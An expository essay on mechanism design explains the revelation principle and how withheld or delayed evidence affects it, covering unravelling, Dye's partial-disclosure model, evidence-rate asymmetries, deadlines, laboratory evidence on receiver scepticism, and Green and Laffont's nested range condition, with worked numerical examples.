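# Mechanism design when agents withhold or delay information

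## What the revelation principle assumes about disclosure

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for collective decisions when the people affected hold the relevant information privately. A government deciding whether to build a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each resident, and a seller does not know what each buyer would pay. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 by treating a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to each set of messages. In 1972 he added the question of whether self-interested participants would want to send honest messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, notes that an agent "may decide to withhold disadvantageous information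 or send false information". Most of the classical theory deals with false information. Agents who say nothing or speak late cause a different problem because of the assumptions behind the revelation principle, the field's central theorem.

### One painting, sealed bids

Suppose a seller has one painting and several interested buyers. The seller is the designer, who sets the rules and makes the decision (economists often say "principal" when the designer faces one agent or a few). The buyers are the agents. Each agent has a type, which is everything the agent knows privately that matters to the decision. Here the type is a single number, how much the painting is worth to that buyer. The outcome is who gets the painting and who pays what. The mechanism is the rule that turns the agents' messages, here their bids, into an outcome.

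Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed a rule for such sales in which everyone submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A buyer can then do no better than to bid what the painting is worth to them. If a buyer values it at 100 and the highest of the other bids is $p$, winning brings a gain of $100 - p$ and losing brings nothing. The buyer therefore wants to win when $p$ is below 100 and lose when it is above, and a bid of 100 ensures both. Lowering the bid to 70 matters only if $p$ lies between 70 and 100, in which case the buyer misses a profitable purchase (with $p = 80$, a gain of 20). Raising it to 120 matters only if $p$ lies between 100 and 120, in which case the buyer wins at a loss.

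This argument holds however the other buyers bid. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. Vickrey saw a practical benefit in this, because bidders with a dominant strategy need not spend effort guessing what the object is worth to their rivals. He also pointed out that the argument assumes that the bidders do not collude.

Under the more familiar rule, where the winner pays their own bid, no such strategy exists. A buyer who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so buyers bid less, and how much less depends on how they expect the others to bid. The standard prediction is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a plan that specifies a message for every type they might have, and no agent expects to gain by changing their message while the others keep to their plans. Vickrey solved the case in which $N$ buyers draw their values independently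 and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each bids the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of their value, so with two buyers each bids half. If the rival bids half their value, a bid of $b$ (up to one half) wins with probability $2b$, so a buyer with value $v$ has an expected gain of $2b(v-b)$, which is largest at $b = v/2$.

### The theorem and its proof

In a direct mechanism, the designer asks each agent only to report a type. The mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by departing from truthful and, where time matters, prompt reporting. Hurwicz required honesty to be a dominant strategy. The weaker and more common version requires only that honesty be an agent's best choice on average when the others are honest. The revelation principle is the theorem that any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism can also be achieved by a truthful direct mechanism.

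Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) gave the first version of the revelation principle, for dominant strategies, though its main purpose was to show that voters can manipulate every significant voting system that does not involve chance. Several economists then independently extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium, including Myerson in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1977, published in a journal in 1979).

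The proof works by simulation. In the earlier example, two buyers each bid half their value. The seller can replace that auction with one that asks each buyer to report a value and enters half of it as their bid. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid. A buyer with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ on winning, for an expected gain of $r(v - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = v$. Because the seller already halves the report, a buyer who also understates their value bids too low and reduces their expected gain. When both report truthfully, the same buyer wins as before, at the same price.

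The general proof is no harder. Let $h$ be the original mechanism's rule from messages to outcomes, and let $s_i^*(t_i)$ be the message that agent $i$ sends in equilibrium when of type $t_i$. The designer builds a direct mechanism with the rule

$$h^*(t_1,\dots,t_n) = h\big(s_1^*(t_1),\dots,s_n^*(t_n)\big).$$

In the new mechanism, the designer takes the reported types, works out the message each agent would have sent in the old one, and applies the old rule to those messages. Because $s^*$ was an equilibrium, an agent of type $t_i$ weakly preferred sending $s_i^*(t_i)$ to sending any other message, including $s_i^*(t_i')$, the message that a different type $t_i'$ would have sent. Reporting $t_i'$ in the new mechanism has the same effect as sending $s_i^*(t_i')$ in the old one, so the agent cannot gain by reporting $t_i'$. Myerson observes in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism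 Design in Economic Theory* (2007), that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

In 1982 Myerson extended the result to agents who also take actions that the designer cannot see. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) summarises the extension as showing that truthful direct mechanisms still suffice. The designer now collects reports and privately recommends an action to each agent, and the incentive constraints must make it worthwhile for agents both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation.

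The theorem makes the search for a mechanism manageable. In an example from Myerson's lecture, an object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer, with every combination equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. An honest seller with value 0 expects a profit of 30, since the price is 10 half the time and 50 the other half. If the same seller claims a value of 80, only the buyer with value 100 will trade, at a price of 90, so the expected profit is 45. This rule is therefore not incentive compatible.

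The revelation principle reduces the search for a better procedure to a few inequalities, so there is no need to examine every haggling procedure anyone could invent. Consider plans that treat the two sides alike and in which two eager traders (a seller at 0, a buyer at 100) always trade at 50. Let $q$ be the probability of trade when just one side is eager, and $y$ the eager side's profit from trading in that case. An eager trader expects $\tfrac12 qy + \tfrac12 \cdot 50$ from being honest and $\tfrac12 q(100-y)$ from pretending to be reluctant, so honesty requires $q \le 25/(50-y)$. The reluctant side refuses to trade at a loss, which caps $y$ at 20. The highest possible $q$ is therefore $5/6$, so some worthwhile trades must fail under any symmetric procedure of this kind.

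### What the theorem leaves open

Under the revelation principle, a designer who can work out how agents would shade or lie under one rule can get the same result from another rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. This does not mean that people will tell the truth in every direct mechanism. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, "There is no presumption that the agents will tell the truth". The principle is consistent with buyers shading their bids when they pay what they bid, and with Myerson's eager seller lying to the split-the-difference mediator.

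Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. In the simplest example, two agents each have one of two types, and each cares only about matching the other's conduct, so both are content if both report truthfully or both lie, and both suffer if only one lies. The designer does best when both are truthful, but in a direct mechanism lying together is also an equilibrium. Adding a third message that corresponds to no type can remove it. Whitmeyer sets the payoffs so that sending this message is better than lying and, once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending it. Truth is then the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism cannot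 include the third message, because each agent has only as many reports as types and the designer's preferred outcome uses them all.

That qualification is serious, but less so when the designer can use payments. If agents' values are private and independent, and the designer can make unrestricted payments that enter everyone's payoff additively, Whitmeyer shows that some direct mechanism has truth-telling as its unique equilibrium and comes arbitrarily close to the original payoff. The simulation also requires the designer to know a lot. To halve the bids correctly, the seller has to know how many buyers there are and how their values are distributed, neither of which is needed for Vickrey's second-price rule.

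### False claims, withholding and delay

Myerson's seller who claims a value of 80 when the true value is 0 makes a false claim. Withholding means not presenting evidence one has, while presenting nothing false. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of someone who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. Nobody can search every place where the coin might be. A finder who leaves it in a drawer and answers no questions has told no lie, but the decision-maker still doesn't know about the coin. Delay means presenting information later than one could have. The finder delays by handing over the coin in October, after a museum has decided where to dig next season on the belief that the site was empty. The coin is genuine, but it arrives too late to be of use.

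The coin also shows the difference between cheap talk and hard evidence. Cheap talk is a claim that any type could freely make, such as "I found a coin". Hard evidence is a document or fact that only some types can present, such as the coin itself, so presenting it proves something. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the more everyday example of a person with ten dollars in their pocket, who can claim to have twenty but cannot take twenty out.

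When people must back their claims with hard evidence, someone with twenty dollars can pass for someone with ten by showing only part of the money, but someone with ten cannot pass for someone with twenty. Guoqiang Tian built economic models on this asymmetry as early as 1989. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) describes the agents in these models as able to understate their endowments but not overstate them. Evidence therefore helps the designer prevent exaggeration but not, on its own, concealment.

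### What the proof takes for granted

The first premise of the revelation principle is that every type can send every message. The proof relies on this when an agent of type $t_i$ considers sending $s_i^*(t_i')$, the message of some other type. The premise holds for cheap talk but may fail when messages include evidence. For example, if the designer replaces a rule that pays a reward for showing the coin with a direct mechanism that pays it for reporting "I am a finder", people without a coin become able to imitate a finder. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, characterised the cases in which the principle still holds when the available messages depend on the agent's true type.

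The designer must also be able to commit in advance to a rule it may later wish to break. In the simulated auction, a buyer tells the seller "0.8" and relies on the seller to charge 0.4. A seller who has just learned that the buyer would pay twice as much has a reason to charge more. Vickrey worried about a similar problem in the second-price auction, where a seller could use a "shill" to submit a fake bid just below the top one. He suggested having a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller saw any of them. Without such a safeguard, buyers who distrust the seller will shade their bids again, because their own bids now influence the price.

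A related problem arises when the designer does not know the distribution of types but can learn it from the messages. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) shows that naively applying the classical revelation principle then fails. The designer can learn the exact distribution from a whole population's truthful reports, but may not have been able to learn it from the vaguer messages those reports replace. The original mechanism and its supposed equivalent can therefore leave the designer with different information.

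The last assumption is that the mechanism controls when information arrives and when agents report it. The order of reports matters even in Myerson's trading example, which has only one round of them. If the eager seller learns that the buyer has reported being eager, the seller gets a certain 50 by reporting honestly, but can get 80 with probability $5/6$, an expected payoff of about 67, by pretending to be reluctant. The plan is incentive compatible only because each trader reports to the mediator in confidence, without having seen the other's report.

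The general version of the revelation principle covers mechanisms with several stages, although it does not hold for some refinements of equilibrium. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) sets aside sequential equilibrium, which also restricts what players may believe after a surprise, because the principle does not hold for it. In a multi-stage direct mechanism, the designer in effect asks agents at every date what they know. An informed agent who waits is answering "nothing yet", as an uninformed agent would. Delay is then another form of imitation that the incentive constraints must rule out, provided that the agent's type includes the date on which the agent learned something.

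The revelation principle only works if the rules are already in force when the information arrives and the designer decides who sees what in the meantime. Often neither condition holds. A firm may learn of a defect years before any regulator opens an inquiry, and buyers who can bid over a period of time can watch each other before committing.

### Silence needs an outcome

An agent can also fail to answer, so a complete rule must assign an outcome to silence. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) explicitly allows players to send the mediator "false or empty messages" and requires the equilibrium to withstand both. The usual solution is to set a default, as in the protocol of *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023), where a mediator who hears nothing from a player acts as if that player had reported some fixed type.

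Under cheap talk, the designer's choice of default doesn't affect whether agents report truthfully. A silent agent gets the outcome of reporting the default type, which any agent could have reported anyway, so silence can't be better than the truth if truth was already the best choice. Strausz shows that this reasoning fails when information is verifiable. Giving an unwanted message the same outcome as a wanted one can then create a new deviation, because that outcome may previously have been available only to agents with the right evidence.

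Models with evidence treat silence as one of the agent's options. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) represents "no evidence" as an item that every type can present and that proves nothing. The designer attaches an outcome to this item, and a type will disclose its evidence only if doing so is at least as good for it as that outcome.

It is hard to set the right outcome for agents who disclose nothing. Suppose a regulator charges factories 10, 20 or 30 according to their emissions, using meter readings that nobody can forge. If factories that submit no reading pay 20, the dirtiest ones will withhold their readings and save 10. If the charge for submitting no reading is 30, no factory gains by withholding one, but a clean factory with a broken meter also pays 30. Which charge does less harm depends on how many of the silent factories are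 hiding a reading and how many never had one.

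## What silence reveals when agents disclose at different rates

Suppose the regulator knows that every factory has a working meter, so a factory that submits no reading must be hiding one. Every factory except the dirtiest will then submit its reading, because the regulator will assume the worst of any that stays silent. This argument, now called unravelling, was developed by Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

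### The unravelling argument and its premises

Suppose each agent is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the designer, with equal probability, and holds a certificate that proves the number. Each agent wants the designer's estimate of its worth to be as high as possible. The designer has promised nothing in advance and makes the best estimate it can. If nobody disclosed, the designer would estimate a silent agent's worth at 3, the average, so agents worth 4 or 5 would disclose. The silent agents would then be worth 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those worth 3 would disclose as well. The average would drop to 1.5, and those worth 2 would disclose. Only agents worth 1 would remain, and the designer would estimate their worth at 1 whether or not they disclosed.

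The agents need not go through these rounds in practice. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, prove that no other equilibrium exists. An agent worth 5 must get an estimate of 5, since otherwise it would gain by proving its value. No agent worth less can therefore be sending the same message, because the estimate would then fall below 5. The best estimate any other agent can get is 4, and an agent worth 4 can secure it with proof. The same reasoning continues down to 1. The equilibrium holds because the designer has sceptical beliefs, meaning that it attributes any incomplete disclosure to the worst type that could have made it.

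The proof works as long as each type can prove something no lower type could, even if the certificates don't state the exact number. For example, if a person shows twenty dollars, a sceptical designer will assume they have no more.

One of several more important premises is that a better belief about the agent always brings the agent a better outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of an employer who must pay a fixed wage and can only hire or reject. The average applicant in the five-value example is worth 3, so if the wage is 2.5, there is an equilibrium in which no applicant proves anything and the employer hires them all. An applicant worth 5 could prove it, but would get the same job at the same wage. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies the general problem, where the designer has a finite list of actions, such as a buyer who can buy nothing, buy a product,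 or buy it with an add-on. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows that full disclosure is the only outcome if the agent can prove any true fact and always prefers a higher action, and if the designer gets diminishing marginal utility from raising the action.

The agent must also know which way to persuade. A cautious job candidate who is unsure whether the interviewer would like proof of past union activity will leave it out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that are similarly unsure of their audience's preferences.

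Unravelling also depends on the cost of disclosure. Verrecchia (1983) analysed firms that pay a fixed cost to disclose, for example because competitors also read the disclosure. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and disclosing costs 0.1, agents worth less than 0.2 stay silent. Silence is then worth 0.1, the average value in that group, and an agent worth exactly 0.2 would also be left with 0.1 after paying to disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that unravelling can survive positive costs if very bad outcomes are common enough or if the cost varies with the value, although accounting researchers often treat Verrecchia's result as general. For example, if values are uniform and disclosing costs a tenth of the agent's value, the best agent in any silent group keeps nine tenths of its value by disclosing and gets only half by staying silent, so every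 silent group unravels.

The remaining premise is that the designer knows the agent has evidence. This fails if some meters may be broken, because a factory usually can't prove that its own meter is broken.

### Silence from agents who may have no evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Jung and Kwon corrected the analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). The model assumes that a manager has evidence only with some probability, and that a manager without evidence can't prove that. Investors who hear nothing therefore can't tell whether the manager knows nothing or knows something bad, and the result is partial disclosure.

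Let $q$ be the evidence rate, here the probability that the agent has evidence, and assume that having evidence is unrelated to the agent's value $x$. Let $v$ be the designer's estimate of a silent agent. An agent with evidence discloses if $x$ is above $v$ and withholds if it is below. In equilibrium $v$ must be correct, so it must equal the average value of everyone who is silent, both the agents without evidence and those with evidence of a value below $v$. Jung and Kwon's condition for this, which Bertomeu and colleagues restate and extend to include costs, is

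$$(1-q)\big(E[x]-v\big) = q\int_{-\infty}^{v}F(x)\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that an agent's value is at most $x$. The left side is the amount by which agents without evidence exceed $v$ on average, weighted by how many there are. The right side is the amount by which the withholders fall short of it, weighted in the same way. As $v$ rises the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is only one solution.

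For values uniform between 0 and 1, $E[x]=\tfrac12$ and the integral is $v^2/2$. The condition becomes

$$qv^2 + 2(1-q)v - (1-q) = 0.$$

Write $s=\sqrt{1-q}$. The positive root is $(s-s^2)/(1-s^2)$, which simplifies to

$$x^* = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The threshold $x^*$ above which agents disclose is also the designer's estimate of those who don't. The disclosure rate, the share of all agents who disclose, is $q(1-x^*) = 1-s$.

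| Evidence rate $q$ | Threshold and value of silence $x^*$ | Disclosure rate | Share of silent agents who are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 68% |

The last two columns are equal because a fraction $s$ of all agents are silent, and a fraction $s$ of the silent agents have no evidence. The more often agents in a group disclose, the more likely it is that a silent one is hiding something. At $q=1$ the threshold reaches zero and unravelling is complete, but the threshold falls slowly. Even when nine in ten agents have evidence, about a quarter of those withhold it.

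The penalty on silence falls on agents who have no evidence to disclose. They are worth 0.5 on average, but the designer values them at 0.41 when $q=0.5$. Agents who withhold evidence are worth about 0.21 on average, and the designer also values them at 0.41, so they gain in total what the agents without evidence lose. The estimate of 0.41 is correct on average for all silent agents, but no single estimate would be right for both kinds.

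A fine for withholding works differently, because it spares agents who had nothing to present. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study such concealment costs in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* and mention the US road safety regulator's $70 million fine on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Suppose that withholding brings an expected fine of 0.1 and that $q=0.5$. At the new threshold, an agent's own value equals the value of silence minus 0.1. The threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.32, and the disclosure rate rises from 29% to 34%. The value of silence rises only from 0.414 to 0.418, so the agents without evidence are no worse off. However, somebody has to find the hidden evidence afterwards.

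### Same prospects, different evidence rates

So far all the agents have had the same evidence rate. Suppose instead that two silent agents have values drawn from the same uniform distribution, but the first has an evidence rate of 0.2 and the second 0.9. The designer estimates the first agent's value at 0.47 and the second's at 0.24. If neither agent has evidence, their expected values are identical, and the estimates differ only because the designer believes the second was more likely to have evidence it could show.

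An agent that discloses evidence can also rank below one that stays silent. An agent with an evidence rate of 0.9 and proof that its value is 0.30 will disclose the proof, because the designer would assign it only 0.24 if it stayed silent. But the designer assigns 0.47 to a silent agent with an evidence rate of 0.2. If this second agent also had proof that its value was 0.30, it would withhold the proof and rank above the first. A designer could prevent this unfair result by ranking every agent that discloses above every silent one, but would then choose worse agents on average.

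Suppose a funder gives one grant to whichever of two applicants it rates higher. Applicant A's evidence rate is 0.2 and applicant B's is 0.9. Their values are independent and uniform. A's rating is never below 0.47, so B can win only by presenting evidence of a value above A's rating. B's value exceeds a rating $r$ with probability $1-r$, and A's rating averages 0.5. B therefore wins with probability $0.9\times0.5$, or 45%, and A wins 55% of the time. The applicant who usually has evidence is at a disadvantage against an equally good one who usually doesn't. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) proved in *Mechanisms with Evidence* that, in allocation problems of this kind, the funder cannot do better by announcing a different rule beforehand.

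None of this depends on the uniform distribution. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proved a general version for agents who may hold many pieces of evidence and can present some of them. Let $f$ and $g$ be two beliefs that a designer might hold about an agent's type. Belief $f$ expects more evidence than $g$ if

$$f(t)\,g(t') \ge f(t')\,g(t)$$

whenever type $t$ could imitate type $t'$ by leaving something out. In other words, $f$ puts relatively more weight on the types that are able to withhold. In the equilibrium that is best for the designer, every type of agent then does at least as well under $g$ as under $f$, whatever the designer's preferences. The converse also holds when the two beliefs consider the same types possible. If every type does at least as well under $g$ for all designer preferences, then $f$ must expect more evidence in this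 sense. In Dye's model, the condition means that each possible piece of evidence has become more likely relative to having none.

When there may be several documents, a designer who expects more of them is certain to be more sceptical only if the likelihood of having more documents relative to fewer rises at every step in the count. Rappoport shows that without this condition the designer may not become more sceptical, even if they think every high count more likely than before.

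Rappoport connects the theorem to the "CSI effect" in criminal trials. Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Rappoport's interpretation is that these jurors expect the prosecution to have more evidence, so they count missing evidence against it. The finding fits the theorem, but jurors who know forensics may also be better at spotting weaknesses in the evidence presented.

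A reputation for honesty, by contrast, raises the value of silence. If half of the agents with evidence always present it, whatever it contains, then a smaller share of silent agents are withholding it. With $q=0.9$, the value of silence rises from 0.24 to 0.30. Strategic agents benefit as much as those without evidence.

Kartik and colleagues show that an agent's threshold doesn't depend on the other agents' evidence rates, even though they all inform the same designer, so long as messages are free and the agents' evidence is independent given the true state. Each agent just tries to leave the best impression it can before the designer hears from the others. When disclosure is costly, an agent at its threshold knows that the designer will underrate it if it stays silent, but it expects the other agents' evidence to correct part of that error without its having to pay. It therefore discloses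 less when others disclose more. If one agent's evidence rate rises, that agent discloses more, the other may disclose less, and the designer can end up worse off.

### One deadline for fast and slow agents

Evidence rates often differ because some agents get their evidence sooner. Suppose that evidence arrives at a constant rate $\mu$ and that the designer makes its decision at a single date $t$. The probability that an agent has evidence by then is $q=1-e^{-\mu t}$, so $s=e^{-\mu t/2}$. The threshold and the disclosure rate become

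$$x^*=\frac{1}{1+e^{\mu t/2}}, \qquad 1-s = 1-e^{-\mu t/2}.$$

The second formula is the formula for the arrival of evidence with $\mu$ halved. By any deadline, the share of agents who have disclosed equals the share who would have had evidence if it had arrived at half the rate. This calculation assumes that the designer can't see when evidence arrived and that the agent cares only about the designer's estimate at date $t$. It doesn't cover when an agent would choose to disclose if earlier estimates mattered too.

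Suppose fast and slow firms are waiting for test results. Fast firms wait one month on average ($\mu=1$ per month) and slow firms wait ten ($\mu=0.1$). With a deadline of two months, 63% of fast firms disclose and 10% of slow ones do. The designer's estimate is 0.27 for a silent fast firm and 0.48 for a silent slow one. A slow firm would need a deadline of twenty months to be in the same position as a fast firm after two.

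A later deadline for everyone can widen the gap between the value of silence from a fast firm and from a slow one. The gap is about 0.21 at two months and peaks at about 0.38 at seven and a half months, when silence from a fast firm is almost conclusive (0.02) and silence from a slow one still means little (0.41). It then shrinks, but is still 0.23 at two years. A designer who extends a deadline from two months to six to be fair to slow firms will get more evidence from both kinds, but will also treat a silent fast firm much more harshly than a silent slow one.

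Silence also loses value over time in a model by Shin (2003), which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe in their survey. A firm has several projects, and at each date its manager may receive proof that a given project has succeeded or failed. In equilibrium the manager announces successes at once and never announces failures, so the share price drops when investors hear nothing. If the law forced the manager to disclose everything, silence would mean only that no news had arrived, and the price would not react.

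### When the designer has the wrong evidence rate

All these calculations assume that the designer knows $q$. Suppose the true rate is $q$ but the designer believes that it is $\hat q$. Write $\hat s=\sqrt{1-\hat q}$. The designer puts silent agents at $\hat v=\hat s/(1+\hat s)$, and agents who know this disclose above $\hat v$. The average value of the agents who remain silent is then

$$V=\frac{(1-q)+q\hat v^2}{2(1-q+q\hat v)}.$$

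Subtracting this from $\hat v$, and using the equation that $\hat v$ solves, gives the designer's error:

$$\hat v - V=\frac{q-\hat q}{2(1+\hat s)^2\,(1-q+q\hat v)}.$$

The designer overrates silent agents when it underestimates how often they have evidence, and underrates them when it overestimates this.

| True rate | Assumed rate | Designer's estimate of the silent | Their true average | Error |
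|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.42 | +0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.27 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.29 | +0.19 |

With a true rate of 0.5, the silent agents' average is lowest, at the equilibrium value of 0.414, when the designer's beliefs about them are correct. It is higher if the designer is either too harsh or too lenient, and Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the designer is too harsh, some agents who would have withheld now disclose. They are worse than the average silent agent, so their leaving raises the average. If the designer is too lenient, the average rises because agents who are better than the average silent agent also stay silent.

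The designer's errors about the rate matter a lot to the agents. When the designer knows the rate, every agent expects an estimate of 0.5 before learning whether it will have evidence, because the penalties and gains from silence cancel out. If an agent's true rate is 0.9 but the designer believes it is 0.2, the agent expects about 0.60. If the true rate is 0.2 and the designer believes it is 0.9, the agent expects only 0.30. Agents would therefore like the designer to think that they rarely have evidence. Rappoport points out that a firm that becomes known for keeping detailed records will face more scepticism, which gives firms a reason to avoid that reputation.

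A designer who deals with many similar agents can correct its estimate of $q$ by counting how many disclose. If it values silent agents at $\hat v$, a fraction $q(1-\hat v)$ of agents will disclose. A designer who assumes a rate of 0.9 sets $\hat v = 0.24$ and expects 68% of agents to disclose. If the true rate is 0.5, only 38% will, and dividing 0.38 by $1-0.24$ recovers the true rate. This works only if the designer is right about how values are distributed. Agents with low values never disclose them, so a designer who sees few disclosures can't easily tell whether agents lack evidence or have lower values than it assumed.

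Agents can also change the distribution of outcomes. In a 2018 model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager secretly chooses a project before learning whether there will be evidence of its outcome. One project is worth 4 for certain, and the other is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability, so 3 on average. Suppose the manager cares only about the share price before the outcome becomes public. If investors expect the safe project, they price a silent firm at 4. A manager who switches to the risky project then gets 6 when there is proof of success and 4 otherwise, so investors can't expect the safe project in equilibrium. The ability to hide failures makes managers prefer risk. In any equilibrium of this model, the firm is worth at least half of what the best project would have delivered, but its value can be arbitrarily close to half.

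### Are people sceptical enough?

The unravelling argument and Dye's model both assume that people draw the right conclusion from an agent's silence. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption directly, because the experimenter can ensure that every agent has evidence. Experimenters usually call the agent the sender and the person who interprets the message the receiver.

In the earlier example of agents worth 1 to 5, receivers with too little scepticism might guess 2.5 when they hear nothing. Senders with a 3, 4 or 5 will then disclose, and those with a 1 or 2 will not. The silent senders are worth 1.5 on average, so the receivers' guess is one point too high. A sender with a 2 does better by staying silent as long as receivers keep guessing 2.5.

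In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple sender-receiver game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to their stated expectations of what receivers would do, which were accurate on average. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Unravelling therefore seems to have failed because of the receivers' mistakes rather than the senders'.

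A small number of credulous receivers is enough to stop unravelling. Suppose that all senders have evidence, that values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a share $\lambda$ of receivers treat silence as no news and guess 0.5. The other receivers know the senders' threshold $x$ and correctly guess $x/2$. A sender who doesn't know which kind of receiver it faces is indifferent when

$$x=\lambda\cdot\tfrac12+(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

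If one receiver in four is credulous, a fifth of senders withhold. Those senders are worth 0.1 on average, but the credulous receivers guess 0.5, which is 0.4 too high.

This threshold has the same form as the one in Dye's model, with $\lambda$ in place of $s$. Senders disclose values above one third when half their audience is credulous, and so do agents with an evidence rate of 0.75 who face a perfectly sceptical designer. We therefore can't tell from the lowest disclosed value whether silence persists because agents lack evidence or because receivers are naive. But with the half-credulous audience, a third of agents are silent and their average value is one sixth, whereas in Dye's model half are silent and their average value is one third.

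Outside the laboratory, these explanations are hard to separate. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, treating every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that the manager knows and investors don't. Having no information counts as an infinite cost. The forecasts included a substantial amount of bad news, which models without random costs rule out. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. This is good evidence that firms differ in how readily they disclose, but it can't establish whether investors interpret silence correctly, because the model assumes they do.

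Receivers' scepticism also depends on what they would like to be true. In an experiment, Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism* compared disclosure games in which the hidden fact was neutral with games in which a sceptical interpretation would either threaten or flatter the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less sceptical than in the neutral games when scepticism would have threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them. A manager may likewise be less sceptical of a subordinate's silence about a project that the manager chose.

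Asking for more than one fact might help, because a sender who reveals only the good one leaves a visible gap. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that raised the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything left out, especially when the sender had disclosed only one of the two. Receivers did not become more sceptical. The extra disclosure came from senders' mistaken belief that they would, so it might not last once senders learned how receivers actually respond.

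## When withheld evidence defeats the revelation principle

In those experiments, as in Dye's model, the party receiving the evidence only interprets what others choose to show. A designer that can commit to a rule beforehand has more power, because it can set the outcome for each document an agent might present and for when an agent presents no evidence. The designer could normally find the best rule by considering only truthful direct mechanisms, but that shortcut can fail when messages include evidence.

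### Three grades and one step of exaggeration

Green and Laffont studied a designer facing one agent whose possible reports depend on its true type. An agent of type $t$ can report any type in the set $M(t)$, which always includes $t$, so honesty is possible. The designer announces a rule that attaches an outcome to each report, and the agent makes the available report whose outcome it likes best. It can't add anything to the report.

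In one example, each applicant has grade 1, 2 or 3 and can report either the true grade or the next one up, except that grade 3 can report only 3. Every applicant prefers a place ($y$) to a rejection ($x$). The designer wants to reject grade 1 and admit grades 2 and 3.

No truthful rule can admit applicants of grades 2 and 3 while rejecting those of grade 1. If it admits grade 3 applicants, it must also admit grade 2 applicants, who could otherwise report 3, and therefore grade 1 applicants, who could otherwise report 2. With one applicant of each grade, the best truthful rule admits all three, and its one mistake is admitting the grade 1 applicant.

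The designer can avoid the mistake by admitting only agents who report grade 3. Agents with grade 2 then get in by overstating their grade, while agents with grade 1 stay out because they can't report grade 3. This is the outcome the designer wanted, but it depends on agents with grade 2 lying.

The simulation argument behind the revelation principle breaks down at an identifiable step. To make the rule truthful, the designer would give each type whatever its old message brought. Grade 2 used to say "3", so saying "2" must now bring a place. Grade 1 could never say "3" but can say "2", and so gains an option it didn't have before. Green and Laffont's nested range condition excludes this. If A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A must be able to pass for C:

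$$t'\in M(t)\ \text{ and }\ t''\in M(t')\ \Rightarrow\ t''\in M(t).$$

Under this condition, anyone who can pass for B could already have sent any message B was sending, so making the rule truthful gives no one a new reason to lie. The condition is also necessary. Wherever it fails, the designer can admit B and exclude A by admitting exactly those who can report C, and no truthful rule can produce that outcome.

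Payments can sometimes remove the incentive to lie. If a place is worth 5 to every applicant and the designer charges 5 for it, an applicant with grade 1 gains nothing by overstating the grade. The exact condition for the case with payments is easy to get wrong. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledged in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”* that Lan Yu had found a mistake in their version of it.

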